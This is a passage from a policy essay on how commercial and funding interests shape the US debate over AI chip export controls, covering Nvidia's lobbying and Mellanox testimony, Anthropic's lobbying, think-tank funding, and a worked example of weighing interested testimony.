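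Nvidia also lobbies through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, is a longtime board member there and helped direct its lobbying, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), which reports that the effort to protect sales to China cost nearly $10.5 million. The investors behind the resolution complain that Nvidia lists the trade associations it supports but not how much of its money they spend on lobbying. Nvidia's filings therefore understate its influence by an unknown amount.

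A trade association can also say things its members might not say themselves. In March 2026 this one opposed the Chip Security Act and called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsored the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. But two weeks after he spoke, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its tracking software, which makes his account easier to believe.

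In December 2026 two House committees released a transcript of Teter's testimony about a promise Nvidia made to China. In 2020 Nvidia needed approval from Chinese regulators to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of computer networking equipment. It agreed to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel, under conditions that it did not make public. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026) reports that Teter believed the regulators feared that moving the work to the United States could cut off Chinese customers. He said Nvidia had planned to keep the engineers in Israel anyway. He also objected to the word "confidential", saying that the terms were "non-public" but not secret from Congress.

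The promise is evidence that China can influence Nvidia both as a customer and through regulators who can block its acquisitions. It is much weaker evidence about Nvidia's motives in 2026, because the company made it two years before the main chip controls existed and, if Teter is right, gave up nothing by making it. The chairmen of the two committees said Teter's explanations left them with more questions.

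### Anthropic and chip controls

Anthropic started lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the second quarter of 2025 it spent $910,000, and Axios (2025) listed export controls and competition with China among the subjects it lobbied on. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and lobbied on export controls again, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It also spent about $1 million more than Nvidia in those six months.

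The controls Anthropic supports on chip exports to China would help its business. Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that are short of chips, sell models that compete with Claude. Chips that don't go to China may go to American buyers instead. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so it has no sales there to lose if Beijing retaliates. Its warnings about how powerful AI will soon be may also appeal to investors as it prepares to go public.

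Critics make a similar complaint about its support for regulation. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". If a rule on security and outside testing cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $40 million would spend half. A large developer could sincerely want such a rule for safety and still gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

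Amodei replied in his January 2025 essay that export controls on chips aren't a way to avoid competition with China, because American companies will still need better models. After a public dispute with David Sacks, he also published a post stressing how much Anthropic had cooperated with the Trump administration. The Commerce Department still imposed export controls on Anthropic itself in June 2026, and the company's models went offline while it negotiated.

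### Who pays for the research

Academics and think tanks have interests too. Ding wants more public money for colleges, though mostly for community colleges. Kapoor and Narayanan have started a research organisation that will be more useful, and probably easier to fund, if institutions are the bottleneck.

Ding's paper on the diffusion marathon came from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND says the centre started the work independently and funded it with income from operations and gifts from philanthropic supporters, whom it lists on its website. Readers can't tell from a list of donors whether any of them wanted a particular conclusion. Donors probably have more influence earlier, when they choose which centres and subjects to support, and those choices can shape the debate even if every author is honest. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million for resilience could have this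 effect on the diffusion-centric side, since it will pay many people to work on a remedy that doesn't require anyone to slow frontier development.

### How much an interested argument should count

Huang's interest in Nvidia's earnings affects how much his word should count as evidence that export controls help Huawei, but not whether the claim is true. Suppose Nvidia would make the claim 95 times in 100 if it were true and 90 times in 100 if it were false. Someone who thought the claim 50 percent likely should move to only 51 percent after hearing it from Nvidia. If an economist with no stake would make the claim 70 times in 100 if it were true and 20 times in 100 if it were false, hearing it from the economist should move the same person from 50 to 78 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a statement from someone with a strong interest can be almost no evidence for a claim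 without being evidence against it. Any data or reasoning the company offers still has to be judged on its merits.

One test of a speaker's position is whether it changes when the speaker's interest does. Chip companies told the Commerce Department in 2023 that Chinese revenue paid for American research. Their interest has hardly changed since, so their consistency proves little. Nvidia's treatment of American customers is more revealing. *NVIDIA’s agreement with a Chinese regulator reportedly ran deeper than Huang’s testimony* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Huang repeatedly told Congress the United States should have "first and most" access to Nvidia's chips. Yet Nvidia had led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have made serving Americans first a legal duty. Huang may support the principle but object to the law, though a voluntary commitment lets Nvidia decide what "first"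 means.

The timing of Amodei's essay is just as hard to interpret. He published it in the month DeepSeek released R1, which was both new evidence of China's abilities and a new competitor for Anthropic. A better test would be whether Anthropic kept supporting broad government power over AI exports after suffering from the controls the Commerce Department imposed on it. Its disclosures can't settle this because they list subjects but not the company's positions. The European Union and India favour spreading AI widely, but they have little prospect of leading at the frontier. Their view would be more persuasive if one of them gained a leading developer and still held it.

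Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight. What Nvidia's staff reportedly told Foster about tracking should therefore count for more than the trade association's public doubts. Ding also spoke against his own interest when he admitted that his theory applies less to military power, as did Narayanan when he admitted that self-improvement could undermine his framework. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that three right-leaning groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, backed the chip bills although a Republican White House opposed them. They risked some influence by doing so, though it may also have pleased supporters who want a tougher line on China.

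Anthropic's claims about its own progress are harder to judge. In August 2026, it publicly described less acceleration than METR's staff saw in the private version of the same report. A company that was only exaggerating to impress investors would have done the opposite. But Anthropic also had a reason to report a lower figure, because a higher one could have triggered the warning threshold in its safety policy.

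The remaining check is whether experts with less at stake agree. Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations, neither of which sells chips, forecast low output from Huawei, and their forecasts count against Nvidia's short-run argument about Huawei. Surveys by economists who don't sell AI support the diffusion-centric expectation that its economic gains will arrive slowly. But agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they share an employer, a funder or the same few sources of data, and much of what outsiders know about frontier research comes from the companies doing it.

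Independent experts have not yet settled whether a frontier lead could be decisive. James Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, while Hendrycks thinks a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Neither runs an AI company, and knowing who funds them would not show which of them is right.
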